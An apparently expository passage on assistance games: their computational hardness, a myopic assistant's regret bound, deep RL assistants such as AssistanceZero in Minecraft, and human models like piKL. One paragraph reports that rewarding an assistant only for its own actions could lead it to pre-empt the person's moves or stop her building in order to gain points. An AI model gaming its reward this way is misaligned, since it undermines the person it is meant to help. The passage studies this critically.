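The proof requires both players to have private observations. The robot in the 2016 game has none, which is why the reduction to a single planner works so well there. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) lets both players keep receiving private information, which makes the game equivalent to a two-player decentralised POMDP. Finding the optimal pair of policies is then NEXP-hard. Many real assistants are closer to this case. A coding assistant may have read files that its user never opened, while the user remembers a meeting that the assistant has no record of.

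Even a single decision can become difficult when the players see different things. In an off-switch game, an assistant decides whether to act or to let a human switch it off. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) explains that, without partial observation, each player can just compare expected values. With partial observation, deciding whether any pair of policies beats a given payoff is NP-complete. The hardness proof takes a known NP-complete problem, dividing a network's nodes into two groups with as many links as possible between them, and turns it into an off-switch game.

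### Helping someone whose behaviour is known

If the designers know how the human will act for every goal, the assistant only has to work out a best response without knowing which goal the human has. Fern and Tadepalli (2010) showed that this problem is still PSPACE-complete, even when every action has a predictable effect. *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) gives the full argument, using a model in which the human and the assistant take turns and the assistant sees everything except the human's goal.

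The proof starts from a logical formula whose variables are alternately "for every" and "there exists", such as

$$\forall x_1\,\exists x_2:\;(x_1\lor x_2)\land(\lnot x_1\lor\lnot x_2)$$

Deciding whether such a formula is true is a standard PSPACE-complete problem. In the corresponding assistance problem, the person secretly picks one of the bracketed clauses as her goal. She sets each "for every" variable by tossing a coin, and the assistant sets each "there exists" variable when its turn comes. The reward is 1 if her clause is true once all the variables are set, and 0 otherwise.

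In this example, the assistant can always make $x_2$ the opposite of $x_1$, which makes both clauses true and gives an expected reward of 1. If the second clause were just $\lnot x_2$, the formula would be false. When $x_1$ came up false, the assistant could satisfy only one clause and would have to guess which one she had picked, so the best expected reward would be 0.75. An expected reward of exactly 1 is possible only if the formula is true. Anyone who could always tell whether an assistant can achieve that reward could therefore tell whether any formula of this kind is true.

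Fern and colleagues call the problems that this proof produces "quite pathological". The person acts at random, so the assistant learns almost nothing about her goal until it is too late to help. In ordinary tasks, people usually reveal their goals by working towards them. Someone who gets out tomatoes to make dinner, for example, narrows down what the dish could be, even if she isn't trying to inform the assistant. The hardness result still holds for problems in general, but its proof relies on people who behave very differently from most users.

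### A short-sighted assistant that does well

Fern and colleagues then studied a narrower class of problems in which help works more as one would expect. Before each of the person's moves, the assistant offers to make one action easier, for instance by opening a door or suggesting a folder. The person accepts whenever the action suits her goal, which earns one point. Otherwise she carries on as if the offer had not been made. An assistant that knew her goal would earn a point every time, so a real assistant's regret, the number of points by which it falls short of that, equals the number of rejected offers.

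Finding the best policy is PSPACE-complete even here, if the environment is random, but a simple rule comes close to optimal. The assistant keeps a list of the goals that her behaviour has not yet ruled out, weighted by how likely each was at the start. It then offers the action that suits the goals with the most total weight. The rule is myopic, because it never plans ahead or makes an offer just to learn something.

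It works because every rejected offer removes at least half of the remaining weight. If the offered action suited at least half, her refusal rules out all of those goals. If it suited less than half, the action she took instead must suit no more than that, and only goals that it suits can remain. A goal with starting probability $p$ can therefore cost at most $\log_2(1/p)$ rejected offers. Averaged over all goals, this gives

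$$\mathbb{E}[\text{regret}]\le\sum_g p(g)\log_2\frac{1}{p(g)}$$

The right-hand side is the entropy of the goal distribution, which measures uncertainty. With 1,024 equally likely folders, it is 10, so the assistant makes at most ten wrong suggestions however long the session lasts. If the person wants one particular folder half the time and the rest are equally likely, the limit falls to about six. Using the wrong starting probabilities raises the limit by the KL divergence between the true distribution and the assumed one. If the starting probabilities are unknown, the assistant can treat every goal as equally likely and still make at most ten mistakes.

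Fern and colleagues also construct problems in which every policy makes at least half that many mistakes on average, so the myopic rule cannot be very far from the best possible in general. If the person has only one acceptable action in each situation for each goal, the rule is optimal.

The limit depends heavily on wrong help being harmless. In the kitchen, an unwanted second piece of bread ruins the soup, so the guarantee doesn't apply. The guarantee also doesn't cover cases like the pie for Alice, where the most useful thing the assistant can do is ask a question. Fern and colleagues suggest that a little planning ahead would handle questions, but they did not test this.

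The paper also reports tests of versions of the rule outside the restricted class, in two game-like tasks with human participants and in a tool that helps people find folders on a computer. The assistants saved people a lot of effort with only modest computation. Planning further ahead improved results slightly but took much more computation. These were simple tasks, and the paper acknowledges that purpose-built programs could have handled them with less computation. Still, a useful assistance policy could be built without an exact solver well before chat assistants existed.

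### A limit on approximate solutions

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* shows that even a good approximation can be intractable in the repeated game it studies, where each player makes one move per round. Unless RP = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can reliably learn to earn more than a fraction $1-1/e$, or about 63 per cent, of what the best pair of policies would earn. Few researchers believe that RP = NP, which would mean that every problem in NP has a fast randomised algorithm.

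The hard cases arise when the person has many preferences and few ways to express them. Suppose she has two buttons, each of which can call up one of three menus. Menu A suits tastes 1 to 6, menu B suits tastes 7 to 12, and menu C suits tastes 1 to 4 and 7 to 9. The best choice is A and B, which together suit all twelve tastes. A planner that starts with the menu that suits the most tastes picks C, then adds B, and covers only ten. Choosing a fixed number of sets to cover as much as possible is called the maximum coverage problem, and Uriel Feige proved in 1998 that guaranteeing more than about 63 per cent of the best coverage is NP-hard.

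A single round of this game, with a taste drawn at random, is also a small assistance game of the 2016 kind, so the limit applies to it too. The limit helps to explain why the faster update of Malik and colleagues removes the exponential dependence on the number of goals but not on the number of possible human moves. The robot still needs a response to every move. With 30 menus and five buttons, there are 30⁵, or about 24 million, sets of responses, and each extra button multiplies the number by 30. Unless P = NP, no improvement to the update can make that growth polynomial in every case.

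The difficulty in this construction disappears if the person has a separate signal for each taste. Someone who can type sentences has a vast number of possible signals, so a chat assistant need not face this problem. Its difficulty is more likely to be interpreting what the person types.

The paper also gives algorithms that reach the 63 per cent level in polynomial time. The assistant keeps a separate learner for each human move and adjusts its responses based on the rewards it sees. Over $T$ rounds, the shortfall per round shrinks in proportion to $T^{-1/4}$, ignoring logarithmic factors, so cutting it to a tenth takes 10,000 times as many rounds. If the two players agree beforehand on a code that lets the human announce a new policy for the assistant, the rate improves to $T^{-1/2}$, and the same reduction takes only 100 times as many rounds.

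These guarantees depend on three demanding conditions. The human has to follow a prescribed algorithm too, recalculating a joint plan from all her past preferences and playing her half of it. The assistant has to observe the reward after every round, which the robot in the 2016 game never does. The sequence of preferences has to be fixed in advance. If it can depend on earlier play, then in some games with three preferences and two human moves, any pair of learners loses at least a sixth of a point per round compared with the best fixed pair. Longer tasks in which the preference stays the same, such as cooking one dinner together, remain an open problem.

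The bounds also take many rounds to become informative. With ten moves for each player, the general bound needs roughly 100 million rounds, if one ignores the logarithm and takes the unknown constant to be 1. With the agreed code, this falls to about 40,000 rounds. Actual learning may be much faster because, as the paper notes, the bounds may be loose in the number of moves. But the result is still better evidence that efficient learning is possible in principle than that a laboratory could use it.

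### From the worst case to a training run

Exact solutions are out of reach for RLHF as well as for assistance games, so intractability alone does not explain why laboratories left assistance games aside. An MDP can be solved in time polynomial in the number of states, but in RLHF the states include every text that a language model might write, and no computer could visit even all the short ones. The optimal policy under a KL penalty has a one-line formula, but computing its probabilities exactly is infeasible because it requires adding up a term for every possible text. Laboratories instead sample a tiny fraction of the texts and accept a policy that is better than the one they started with.

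A fair comparison would therefore be between approximate methods for both designs. The theorems are less informative here, because a worst-case result shows that some hard problems exist but not how common they are. *Independent Learning of Nash Equilibria in Partially Observable Markov Potential Games* (2026) describes a similar gap for POMDPs. Learning a near-optimal policy can take exponentially many samples in general, but only polynomially many if the observations reveal enough about the hidden state, though the computation may still be hard. People's ordinary behaviour often reveals a good deal about what they want. *AssistanceZero* also takes advantage of the simpler target by training a network to approximate the best response to a fixed model of the human.

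The theorems help explain why early research stayed with kitchens and small grids. That research sought optimal policy pairs, and exact methods ran out of memory or time almost immediately. The theorems also explain why nobody can offer a general-purpose assistant with a proof that it is optimal, or even close to optimal, for every task. A developer who needed such a proof would have good reason to avoid assistance games, but the laboratories that built the separate pipeline had no such proof for their own policies either.

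Partial observation makes approximation harder in one way that doesn't arise in text generation. An assistance policy has to remember what the person did earlier, and the value of its next action depends on how she will respond. The theorems show that this is a source of difficulty, but they can't show how much it would slow down a trained network.

An assistance policy that falls short of the optimum can still do better than an exact solution to an easier problem. With the three menus, the best possible pair satisfies twelve tastes and the simple planner satisfies ten. If the assistant ignores the buttons, the problem is easier, but the exact solution is to always serve the most popular menu, which satisfies seven.

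## Training assistance policies with deep reinforcement learning

Instead of solving an assistance game exactly, researchers can train a neural network to approximate the best response to one fixed model of the human. The network plays the game many times with a simulated person, and a reinforcement learning algorithm such as PPO improves it. This worked on a small problem in 2017. On a much larger problem in 2025, PPO barely learned to help, and the method that succeeded learned separately to predict what the person wants.

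### The human as part of the environment

A human with a fixed policy becomes part of the assistant's environment. If $\pi^H(a^H\mid s,\theta)$ is the chance that she takes each action in state $s$ when she wants θ, averaging over her moves gives the chance of each next state:

$$P(s'\mid s,\theta,a^R)=\sum_{a^H}\pi^H(a^H\mid s,\theta)\,T(s'\mid s,a^H,a^R)$$

The assistant is then the only decision-maker in a POMDP, and it revises its belief after each of her moves:

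$$b'(\theta)\;\propto\;b(\theta)\,\pi^H(a^H\mid s,\theta)$$

A program can easily compute this sum for the kitchen's two recipes, but it cannot store a probability for every house somebody might want to build.

A recurrent network carries a fixed-length list of numbers from step to step and updates it with each new observation. The belief state is calculated from the history of play, so a network that stores the right information about that history can in principle act just as well without computing probabilities. Designers don't have to specify what it should store, because training reinforces storing whatever information leads to more reward. In the kitchen, storing which ingredient she put down first would be enough.

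Reinforcement learning can train the assistant in simulation even though the assistant never observes its reward during play. The training program draws θ, so it can calculate the reward and use it to adjust the network. Once trained, the assistant needs only the history to choose its actions.

### Helping someone who is still learning

*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* used deep reinforcement learning to train a robot to assist a person who doesn't yet know what she likes. In each of 50 rounds, she suggests one of four options, and the robot chooses that option or another. Each option has its own fixed probability of giving a reward of 1, and otherwise gives 0. She sees the reward, but the robot sees only her suggestions and its own choices.

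Lawrence Chan began the project in June 2017 as an intern at UC Berkeley. He found it easy to simulate the person but hard to find the best robot policy. The robot doesn't know the four probabilities or what the person currently believes about them, so an explicit belief state would be a distribution over her distributions. POMDP solvers at the time worked poorly with that much hidden information, and planners that search before every move were too slow for experiments with many thousands of games. Chan's team instead used PPO to train a small recurrent network, which was unusual then but is standard now. He had it working by the end of August. That autumn he wrote a conventional POMDP solver and ran it for hours, which confirmed that PPO had found optimal policies in some of the environments.

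The table shows how much assistance changed the total reward over 50 rounds for each of five simulated learners. In the last column, the assistant had trained with someone who knew the best option and made only occasional mistakes.

| Simulated learner | How it chooses | Assistant trained with this learner | Assistant trained with someone who already knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε-greedy | the option with the best record, or sometimes a random one | +2.13 | −3.95 |
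| win-stay-lose-shift | the same option after a payoff, otherwise a random other one | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Thompson sampling | each option with the probability that it is the best | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| upper credible limit | options that might turn out to be good, with some noise | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Gittins index | close to the best possible play | −0.71 | −1.50 |

Assistance helped every learner that had clear room to improve. The Gittins learner scored 0.71 points lower with assistance. The robot could have avoided any loss by copying the learner's suggestions, so the trained policy must have been at least 0.71 points worse than the best response.

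A learner that plays badly alone gained the most from assistance. This learner, win-stay-lose-shift, suggests the same option again if it has just paid off and switches if it hasn't, so the robot can work out every payoff and play almost as if it saw them. Together they fell 3.5 points short of always choosing the best option, compared with 3.2 for the best learner playing alone. Across twelve variants of the learners, those whose early suggestions carried more information about the best option did better with assistance. The correlation between that information and the remaining shortfall was −0.82.

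In another version, the robot decides each round whether to choose an option itself or let the person choose. The trained policy first tried the options in turn so she could learn about them, then let her choose for a while, and finally took over with the option she seemed to prefer. Nobody had programmed these phases. When the simulated person already knew the best option, the robot skipped the exploration.

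The assistants also helped some learners they had not been trained with. The one trained with the ε-greedy learner helped all four of the weaker learners, but the one trained with the Gittins learner made things worse for five of the six simulated people, including the one who already knows the rewards. So PPO and a network with memory could find good assistance policies, at least with four options and a world that did not change between rounds.

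### Planning with an explicit belief

Other researchers kept the explicit belief and tried to reduce the computation needed for planning. De Peuter and Kaski (2022), in *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems*, designed an assistant that suggests actions to a person who makes the final decision. It maintains beliefs about her reward function and about biases that might make her reject good advice. To choose a suggestion, it runs many short simulations, each assuming a reward function and a set of biases drawn from its current beliefs. The search also takes into account that a suggestion reveals more about her when people with different reward functions or biases would respond to it differently.

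The method needs a formula for how people respond to advice. In De Peuter and Kaski's formula, the person first picks an action herself and then considers switching to the suggestion. The chance that she switches follows the same curve as the reward model's preference formula.

In simulations of planning a day trip and managing stock, the person earned more reward with this assistant than when a system first inferred her reward function and then took over. This result favours combining inference with help, but the two conditions also differed in who made the final decision. The assistant depends on a formula for her choices, which would be difficult to write for a task with thousands of possible actions.

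### A house that only one player can see

*AssistanceZero* tested deep reinforcement learning on a task of that size. A person and an assistant build a house in a simplified version of Minecraft, and only the person can see the plan. The world is an 11 by 10 by 10 grid, and each position is empty or holds one of nine types of block. Players can move, place a block, break one or do nothing. This gives over 20,000 possible actions, although usually only a small share are valid at any moment.

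The reward parameters θ are the plan for the house. The program counts the placements and removals still needed to finish the house, and both players gain a point when that number falls by one and lose a point when it rises by one. There are about $10^{400}$ possible plans, compared with fewer than 20 possible goals in earlier work. The plans used in training are much less varied than the full set of possible plans, because they come from a dataset of houses that people had built. Houses have walls, floors and roofs, so a few blocks can reveal a lot about the rest.

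An assistant needs little knowledge of the plan to dig out the foundation once the person has outlined it, but it needs much more to add the final decorations. In the main comparison of algorithms, a network trained to imitate human players simulated the person. The table gives averages over 1,000 games with houses that the assistants had not seen in training.

| Assistant | House completed | Blocks the simulated person placed or broke | Share of the house built by the assistant |
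|---|---|---|---|
| none | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO with memory | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| PPO without memory | 72.4% | 200 | 2.2% |
| the same, rewarded only for its own actions | 74.0% | 200 | 3.5% |
| the same, with an extra training signal for placing correct blocks | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

AssistanceZero built over a quarter of the house, and together it and the simulated person completed more of the plan. It saved the person 42 actions, while the best PPO assistant saved nine.

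### Why PPO did so badly

PPO built houses easily when it could see the plan. The researchers think it failed as an assistant because it had to learn to predict the plan and act on its predictions at the same time, from a very noisy reward. Part of the noise comes from the shared reward, which also depends on the person's moves. Good decisions can also turn out badly. If the assistant is 60 per cent sure that a block belongs somewhere, placing it gains 0.2 points on average, but each attempt yields either +1 or −1. It therefore takes roughly 100 attempts to distinguish the average gain from zero with much confidence. The game also lasts up to 1,500 steps, so many later actions affect the score too.

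Early in training, the assistant places most of its blocks incorrectly, so the clearest training signal is that building loses points. The policy therefore learns to do almost nothing.

To reduce the noise, the team tried rewarding the assistant only for its own actions. They point out that this no longer solves the assistance game and could be dangerous. If the person is about to place the right block and the assistant places it first, the assistant gains a point, though the house is no further along than it would have been anyway. The assistant could also gain by keeping the person from building at all. The best PPO result in the table depends on this change. The effect of the change alone is doubtful, because in the paper's longer list of 21 PPO variants, an assistant trained with what appear to be the same settings built nothing.

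The team also trained PPO's network to predict the plan as a side task. With the best of the other settings, the assistant's share fell from 7.2 to 2.8 per cent. Learning to predict was not enough to make PPO work, because PPO still had to learn from the noisy reward how to turn a prediction into useful actions. AssistanceZero instead uses its predictions directly to plan.

### Four outputs and a search

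AssistanceZero extends AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned to play chess and Go by combining a neural network with a search through possible moves. AlphaZero's search uses the rules of the game to determine what each move leads to and which outcomes count as a win. An assistant has no such rules, because the next state depends on what the person does and the reward depends on her hidden plan, so AssistanceZero has to predict both.

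The assistant's recurrent network takes the history of play as input and has four outputs, or heads. As in AlphaZero, the policy head suggests promising actions and the value head estimates future reward. The goal head gives the probability of each block type at every position in the finished house, and the fourth head predicts the person's next action.

The goal head replaces $10^{400}$ possible plans with 11,000 probabilities, one for each of ten contents at 1,100 positions. This is enough to estimate the immediate reward, because the number of changes still needed is a sum over positions. If a position is empty and the network predicts a 70 per cent chance that it should be wood and a 30 per cent chance that it should stay empty, placing wood there is worth 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points. Separate probabilities cannot express that a house will be all stone or all brick, but once the person places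 a stone, the network makes a new prediction and can raise the probability of stone everywhere.

During training, the program runs 100 short simulations before each move. At every simulated step, it picks the assistant action with the highest value of

$$Q(h,a)+c\,\pi(a\mid h)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(h,b)}}{1+N(h,a)}$$

where $h$ is the history, $Q$ the average result of action $a$ so far, $N$ the number of times the search has tried an action, π the policy head's probability and $c$ a constant, here 1. After 16 tries in total, an action with probability 0.5 that the search has tried seven times gets a bonus of 0.25. One with probability 0.1 that it has never tried gets 0.4, so the search will soon look at it too.

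The program then samples a human action from the network's prediction, works out the new state and estimates the reward from the predicted plan. It continues until it reaches a situation it has not yet simulated, uses the network to evaluate that situation and updates the averages along the simulated path with the result. Because the simulated human action becomes part of the history, the network updates its prediction of the plan during the simulation. The search can therefore show that waiting for the person's next block may be better than guessing.

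### What each head learns from

All four heads are trained together. At each step, the loss is

$$\begin{aligned}L={}&\lambda_1 D_{\text{KL}}(\pi^{\text{search}}\,\|\,\pi)+\lambda_2(\hat V-G)^2-\lambda_3\log\hat p(\theta\mid h)\\&+\lambda_4 D_{\text{KL}}(\hat p(\theta\mid h)\,\|\,\hat p_{\text{old}}(\theta))-\lambda_5\log\hat p(a^H\mid h)\end{aligned}$$

The first term trains the policy head to imitate the search, which usually chooses better than the head alone. The second moves the value estimate $\hat V$ towards the reward $G$ that the pair went on to earn. The third and fifth are ordinary supervised learning terms that train the network to give a high probability to the actual plan and to the person's actual move. A simulation provides these labels automatically, because the program picked the plan and ran the simulated person.

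The fourth term keeps predictions close to those the network made when the program collected the data. Without it, the goal head overfitted to the most recent houses in its training data. In a separate test, removing this term lowered the assistant's share of the house from 25.2 to 18.1 per cent, though both figures are uncertain by about five points. Removing the network's memory lowered the share to about zero. Every observation shows which player last changed each block, but that evidently could not replace a memory of the whole game.

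### A separation inside the assistant

AssistanceZero separates goal prediction from action selection, much as RLHF separates the reward model from the policy. In both, one part learns what people want through supervised learning, which gives a much clearer training signal than the reward from a long game.

A reward model gives each output one fixed score, whereas AssistanceZero's goal head produces a new set of probabilities after every move. The goal head learns from simulated plans, its training data come from games that the current assistant played, and it shares most of its network with the policy head. A laboratory couldn't train the goal head once, freeze it and reuse it with a different policy, as it could with a reward model.

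The finished assistant still has to act without knowing the plan. In one recorded example, it built the walls of a house too tall. When the person broke one of the extra blocks, it inferred the right height and removed the others. The assistant can also run without the search. It built 27.3 per cent of the house using the policy head alone, compared with 27.0 per cent with the search. Rohin Shah defines a joint assistance policy by what a system does in use, so this assistant counts as one even though its training separates prediction from action.

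### The computation behind the comparison

The training settings in *AssistanceZero* imply 500 rounds of 64 steps in each of 256 parallel games, or 8.2 million steps. If a person had played the human's part at one action per second, a single training run would have taken nearly 2,300 hours. With 100 simulations per move, the search ran about 820 million simulations, each needing roughly one network evaluation.

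PPO trained for 4.9 million steps and needed only about one evaluation per step. AssistanceZero kept its advantage without search at test time, so extra computation during play does not explain it, but the two methods did not use equal computation during training. More training might have helped PPO, although a policy that has learned to do nothing collects little evidence about how to build.

These compute requirements seem manageable for a university group. The simulator runs about 100 times as fast as Minecraft, and during play, a search with 20 simulations per move could run fast enough for the real game on an older consumer graphics card. The paper doesn't give total GPU time, and its figures don't show how much compute the same search would need with a large language model, which uses far more per evaluation.

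### Fine-tuning, and the missing RLHF baseline

The team also compared AssistanceZero with assistants trained in ways that resemble current practice. They generated 10,000 games in which a simulated person built houses alone, removed the house plans from the records, and trained a network to predict the person's next action. This step imitates pretraining and produces a kind of autocomplete. They then fine-tuned the network on an experienced human assistant's moves, just as developers fine-tune models on example answers before RLHF.

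The simulated person in this test combined imitation with planning and was better at building. Alone, it completed 90.0 per cent of the house with 245 actions. The fine-tuned assistant reduced the simulated person's actions to 241 and built 2.9 per cent of the house. An AssistanceZero assistant trained with this simulated person reduced them to 179 and built 26.0 per cent.

The gap is large, and poor tuning probably doesn't explain it, since the team tried 540 combinations of settings for the fine-tuned assistant. But that assistant learned from only nine games of expert help, while AssistanceZero could practise for millions of steps with the true plan as a label. Language model developers would normally have far more demonstrations. The result is therefore better evidence that simulated practice helps when demonstrations are scarce than that assistance games are better than fine-tuning in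 general.

The researchers did not include a full RLHF baseline. They explain that RLHF usually treats the assistant as the only agent, which makes it hard to apply when there is a second player. With language models, people also usually compare conversations that differ only in the last message. The equivalent here would be to compare single moves, but more than half of an assistant's moves only change its position, and people could not easily judge whether a step left is more helpful than a step up. The researchers add that fine-tuning alone often performs nearly as well as RLHF in language models.

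Single moves are hard to compare, but people could have compared longer stretches of play, as Christiano and colleagues' contractors did with clips of robots. A program could also have done the labelling, preferring whichever stretch brought the house closer to the plan. Either baseline would have taken extra work, and long clips of two players might have been hard to judge fairly. Without an RLHF baseline, the experiments show that an assistance game of this size is trainable, but not that the result is better than RLHF would have produced.

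### Follow-up work in 2025 and 2026

The team released its code as the package *Minecraft Building Assistance Game*, which includes all the experiments in the paper. Gensyn's *Introducing BlockAssist* presents an open-source Minecraft demonstration built on the same set-up, and the company plans to extend the approach to other fields. The demonstration shows that outsiders could use the idea, but it does not independently test the 27 per cent result.

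Work on small assistance problems has also continued. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) still treats planning over beliefs as too slow to do while the assistant is running. It gives an exact solution for problems in which a single step can resolve the assistant's uncertainty. The two-step kitchen has this property if the cook follows the convention, since her first ingredient then reveals the recipe. In *MindZero* (2026), a helper watches someone assemble two coloured blocks in a grid world and has to infer which ones she wants. It can offer little help if it waits too long, but it can lose a lot of time if it commits too early to the wrong pair. The goals are far simpler than building a house, but the assistant faces the same choice between acting and waiting.

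*AssistanceZero* also outlines how to apply the method to chat assistants. Messages would replace moves, and a written task description would be the hidden goal. One language model would play the user, and another would see the description and judge at the end whether the assistant had completed the task. An assistant that fooled the simulated user would still get a low score from the judge. The assistant would also have a reason to ask questions, because it would earn its reward over a whole conversation.

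*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) describes similar training. A language model extracts each user's underlying aim from a large collection of real conversations, and a simulated user then pursues that aim over several turns. The judge is also given the aim, but the assistant is given only the conversation and learns by reinforcement learning. This is close to an assistance POMDP, and the assistant starts out as a language model that can already infer a good deal about what people want. It may therefore avoid the difficulty PPO had in Minecraft, where the network had to learn about houses and helping from scratch.

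*Mind2Dialogue* (2026) also hides information from the assistant but uses no reinforcement learning. It simulates users with changing beliefs, goals and circumstances, and uses this hidden information to produce replies. It then fine-tunes a model to give the same replies without seeing the information. This resembles AssistanceZero's use of the true plan as a training label, except that the model learns the replies directly and doesn't have to plan.

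For programming, *AssistanceZero* proposed representing the user's goal as a set of hidden tests that the code should pass. *SWE-Journey* (2026) uses a similar setup to evaluate assistants rather than train them. A language model plays one of four kinds of user, from someone who cannot code to a software architect, and reveals its requirements gradually. It has a hidden list of subtasks and can run hidden tests on the assistant's code. The thirteen assistants evaluated could stop to ask the simulated user questions, and a session ended early if the user lost confidence in the assistant.

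All these language-model systems depend on how the simulated user reacts. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators* calls the user the environment's transition function, because the user's reply determines what the assistant sees next. If real users reply differently from the simulated one, the assistant has been trained in a different environment from the one it is used in.

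## The model of the human that a joint policy needs

An assistant trained in simulation needs a simulated person to assist, and the program that plays this person is called the human model. It shapes what the assistant learns to infer from the person's moves, and it determines how the person responds to the assistant's moves. RLHF can do without most of this simulation because its reward model only has to score finished outputs.

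### A partner for eight million steps

When an assistant misplaces a block in Minecraft, the person may break it, build around it or wait to see what comes next. A recorded game shows only how she reacted to the assistant's moves in that game. During training, the assistant tries millions of moves that nobody has reacted to, so a model of the human has to simulate her reaction at every step.

Real people could do this in principle. At one action per second, they would need nearly 2,300 hours to play the 8.2 million steps of an *AssistanceZero* training run. The simulated builders finish about as much of a house in 20 minutes as in a full game of 1,500 steps, which suggests about 0.8 seconds per step. At that pace, a run would take about 1,820 hours, or roughly a year of full-time work. With one person in each of the 256 parallel games, each person would play for just over seven hours, plus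 time spent waiting for network updates.

A large laboratory could do that once, since OpenAI's summarisation project used thousands of labeller hours. But the recorded reactions would be of little use for the next assistant, and researchers rarely train only once. The Minecraft team trained an assistant with each of eight human models and tried 21 variants of PPO. If all these runs had the listed lengths, playing the human's part would have taken people about 37,500 hours.

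### From perfect rationality to imitation

The simplest human model is a perfectly rational person, who always takes the action with the highest value given her goal. Designers can build one from the reward function and a good planner, without any data on people. But an assistant that uses this model will mistake an error for a deliberate choice. In the kitchen, if someone who wants a sandwich picks up a tomato by accident, the assistant concludes with certainty that she wants soup, and no later evidence can change its belief.

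A Boltzmann-rational person makes mistakes, but makes costly ones less often. If $Q_\theta(s,a)$ is the value of action $a$ in state $s$ to someone who wants θ, she chooses it with probability

$$\pi^H(a\mid s,\theta)=\frac{e^{\eta\,Q_\theta(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'}e^{\eta\,Q_\theta(s,a')}}$$

At η = 0 she acts at random, and as η grows she approaches perfect rationality. Suppose η is 2, and an ingredient is worth 1 if her recipe needs it and 0 if it doesn't. She then picks up a tomato about 6 per cent of the time if she wants a sandwich and a third of the time if she wants soup. An assistant that starts from even odds and sees her pick up a tomato still gives the sandwich a 16 per cent chance, so it can revise its guess if her next moves suggest a sandwich.

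The formula treats mistakes as noise, but many human errors are systematic. People forget things, plan only a few steps ahead and put off what they mean to do. If someone repeats the same mistake, an assistant that assumes mistakes are random will take the repetition as evidence that they want the result.

Imitation avoids assumptions about rationality. In its usual form, behaviour cloning, a network learns from recorded games to predict the person's next action from the current situation. But small errors accumulate, because one odd move leads to a situation that no recorded player was in, where the next prediction is worse.

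The fourth candidate, piKL, combines imitation with planning. It searches for moves that earn reward, as AlphaZero does, but starts from the imitation model's probabilities and favours moves that a person would plausibly make. It roughly maximises reward minus a penalty for departing from the imitation model, much like the KL penalty in RLHF. A constant sets the weight of the penalty relative to the reward.

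### Eight models from eighteen games

The Minecraft team trained two models of the human from rewards alone, one with AlphaZero and the other with PPO and a bonus for varied choices, which approximates Boltzmann rationality. For the other models, they recorded 18 games by five people. In half the games the person built alone, and in the other half an experienced player helped without seeing the plan or talking to the person. The team trained one imitation model on each half and one on all 18 games, then made a piKL version of each.

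The table compares the models with real players. Cross-entropy measures how badly a model predicts people's moves, so lower is better. The last two columns show how much of the house each model finished when it built alone.

| Human model | Cross-entropy, person alone | Cross-entropy, person with assistant | Built after 5 minutes | Built after 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.23 | 12.24 | 96% | 100% |
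| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 6.52 | 97% | 100% |
| imitation, solo games | 2.11 | 2.15 | 13% | 58% |
| imitation, assisted games | 2.13 | 2.06 | 18% | 71% |
| imitation, all games | 1.89 | 1.99 | 17% | 71% |
| piKL, solo games | 2.18 | 2.37 | 40% | 82% |
| piKL, assisted games | 2.25 | 2.29 | 42% | 92% |
| piKL, all games | 1.98 | 2.20 | 44% | 91% |
| real players | – | – | 42% | 95% |

If the figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, a cross-entropy of 1.89 means that the model typically gave the person's actual move a probability of about 15 per cent, which is good for a game with over 20,000 possible actions. Guessing evenly among 20,000 actions would score about 9.9. The PPO model predicted people worse than that because it gave high probability to the moves an efficient builder would make, and people made other moves.

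The imitation models predicted single moves best but built far too slowly, as one would expect if their errors accumulated. Planning corrected the speed but made the predictions slightly worse. The planning model matches real players closely partly because the team considered both measures when choosing piKL's constant. The model had built 60 per cent after five minutes with a constant of 10 and 36 per cent with a constant of 50, and the team settled on 30. Because there were only 18 games to learn from, details of the training also mattered a lot. The best imitation model's cross-entropy rose from 1.89 to 2.41 when the team left out the extra examples it had made by shuffling block types in the training data.

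The team then tested the assistant trained with each human model by having it play 100 games with each of the eight models. Assistants trained with the PPO and AlphaZero models did worst overall, and those trained with piKL did best, both in how much of the house was built and in how much work they saved. The most accurate predictor of single moves did not produce the best assistant. A training partner also has to behave plausibly over a whole game.

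### Sixteen people try the assistant

All of those tests used simulated people. The team also tested the assistant trained with the last piKL model in the table with 16 real participants. Each built the same house five times, once for practice and then once in each of four conditions: alone, with the fine-tuned assistant, with the piKL-trained assistant and with an experienced human player. The team varied the order of the conditions, because people get faster at building a house they have built before, and did not tell participants which assistant they had.

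On a five-point scale of helpfulness, participants rated the fine-tuned assistant 1.7 ± 0.3 on average, AssistanceZero 3.1 ± 0.4 and the human expert 4.0 ± 0.5 (90 per cent confidence intervals). Participants placed and broke significantly fewer blocks with AssistanceZero than when they built alone (p < 0.05 in a one-sided test).

Sixteen people are enough to show a difference as large as that between 1.7 and 3.1. The gap to the human expert is less certain because the two intervals just touch. The study would probably have missed a difference of less than half a point between two assistants. It also can't show how results vary with experience of the game, and it used only one person to represent human experts.

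A larger sample would not have removed two other limits. Participants could see the plan of the house as a transparent overlay, so they knew exactly what they wanted, while users often don't. They also never tried assistants trained with the other seven human models. The study shows that training with piKL produced an assistant that helps real people, but the evidence that piKL was a better choice than the alternatives comes only from simulation.

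### When the assistant expects the wrong partner

AlphaZero learned to beat people at chess without any model of how people play. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) uses two small games to explain why that approach does not carry over to helping people. In the competitive game, the program plans for the opponent's best reply and expects 3 points, but gets 7 because the opponent blunders. In the cooperative game, it relies on its partner to make the best move and expects 8, but the partner makes a similar blunder and both get 1, the worst possible result.

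They tested this in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks put onions in a pot, wait for the soup and serve it. Some agents trained with copies of themselves or with other agents. Another trained with PPO alongside an imitation model of human players, fitted to about eight recorded games for each kitchen. The agents trained with copies of themselves scored very well with each other and drastically worse with a simulated human. With 60 real players, the agent trained with the imitation model did better than the others in three of the five kitchens and about as well as the best of them in the other two.

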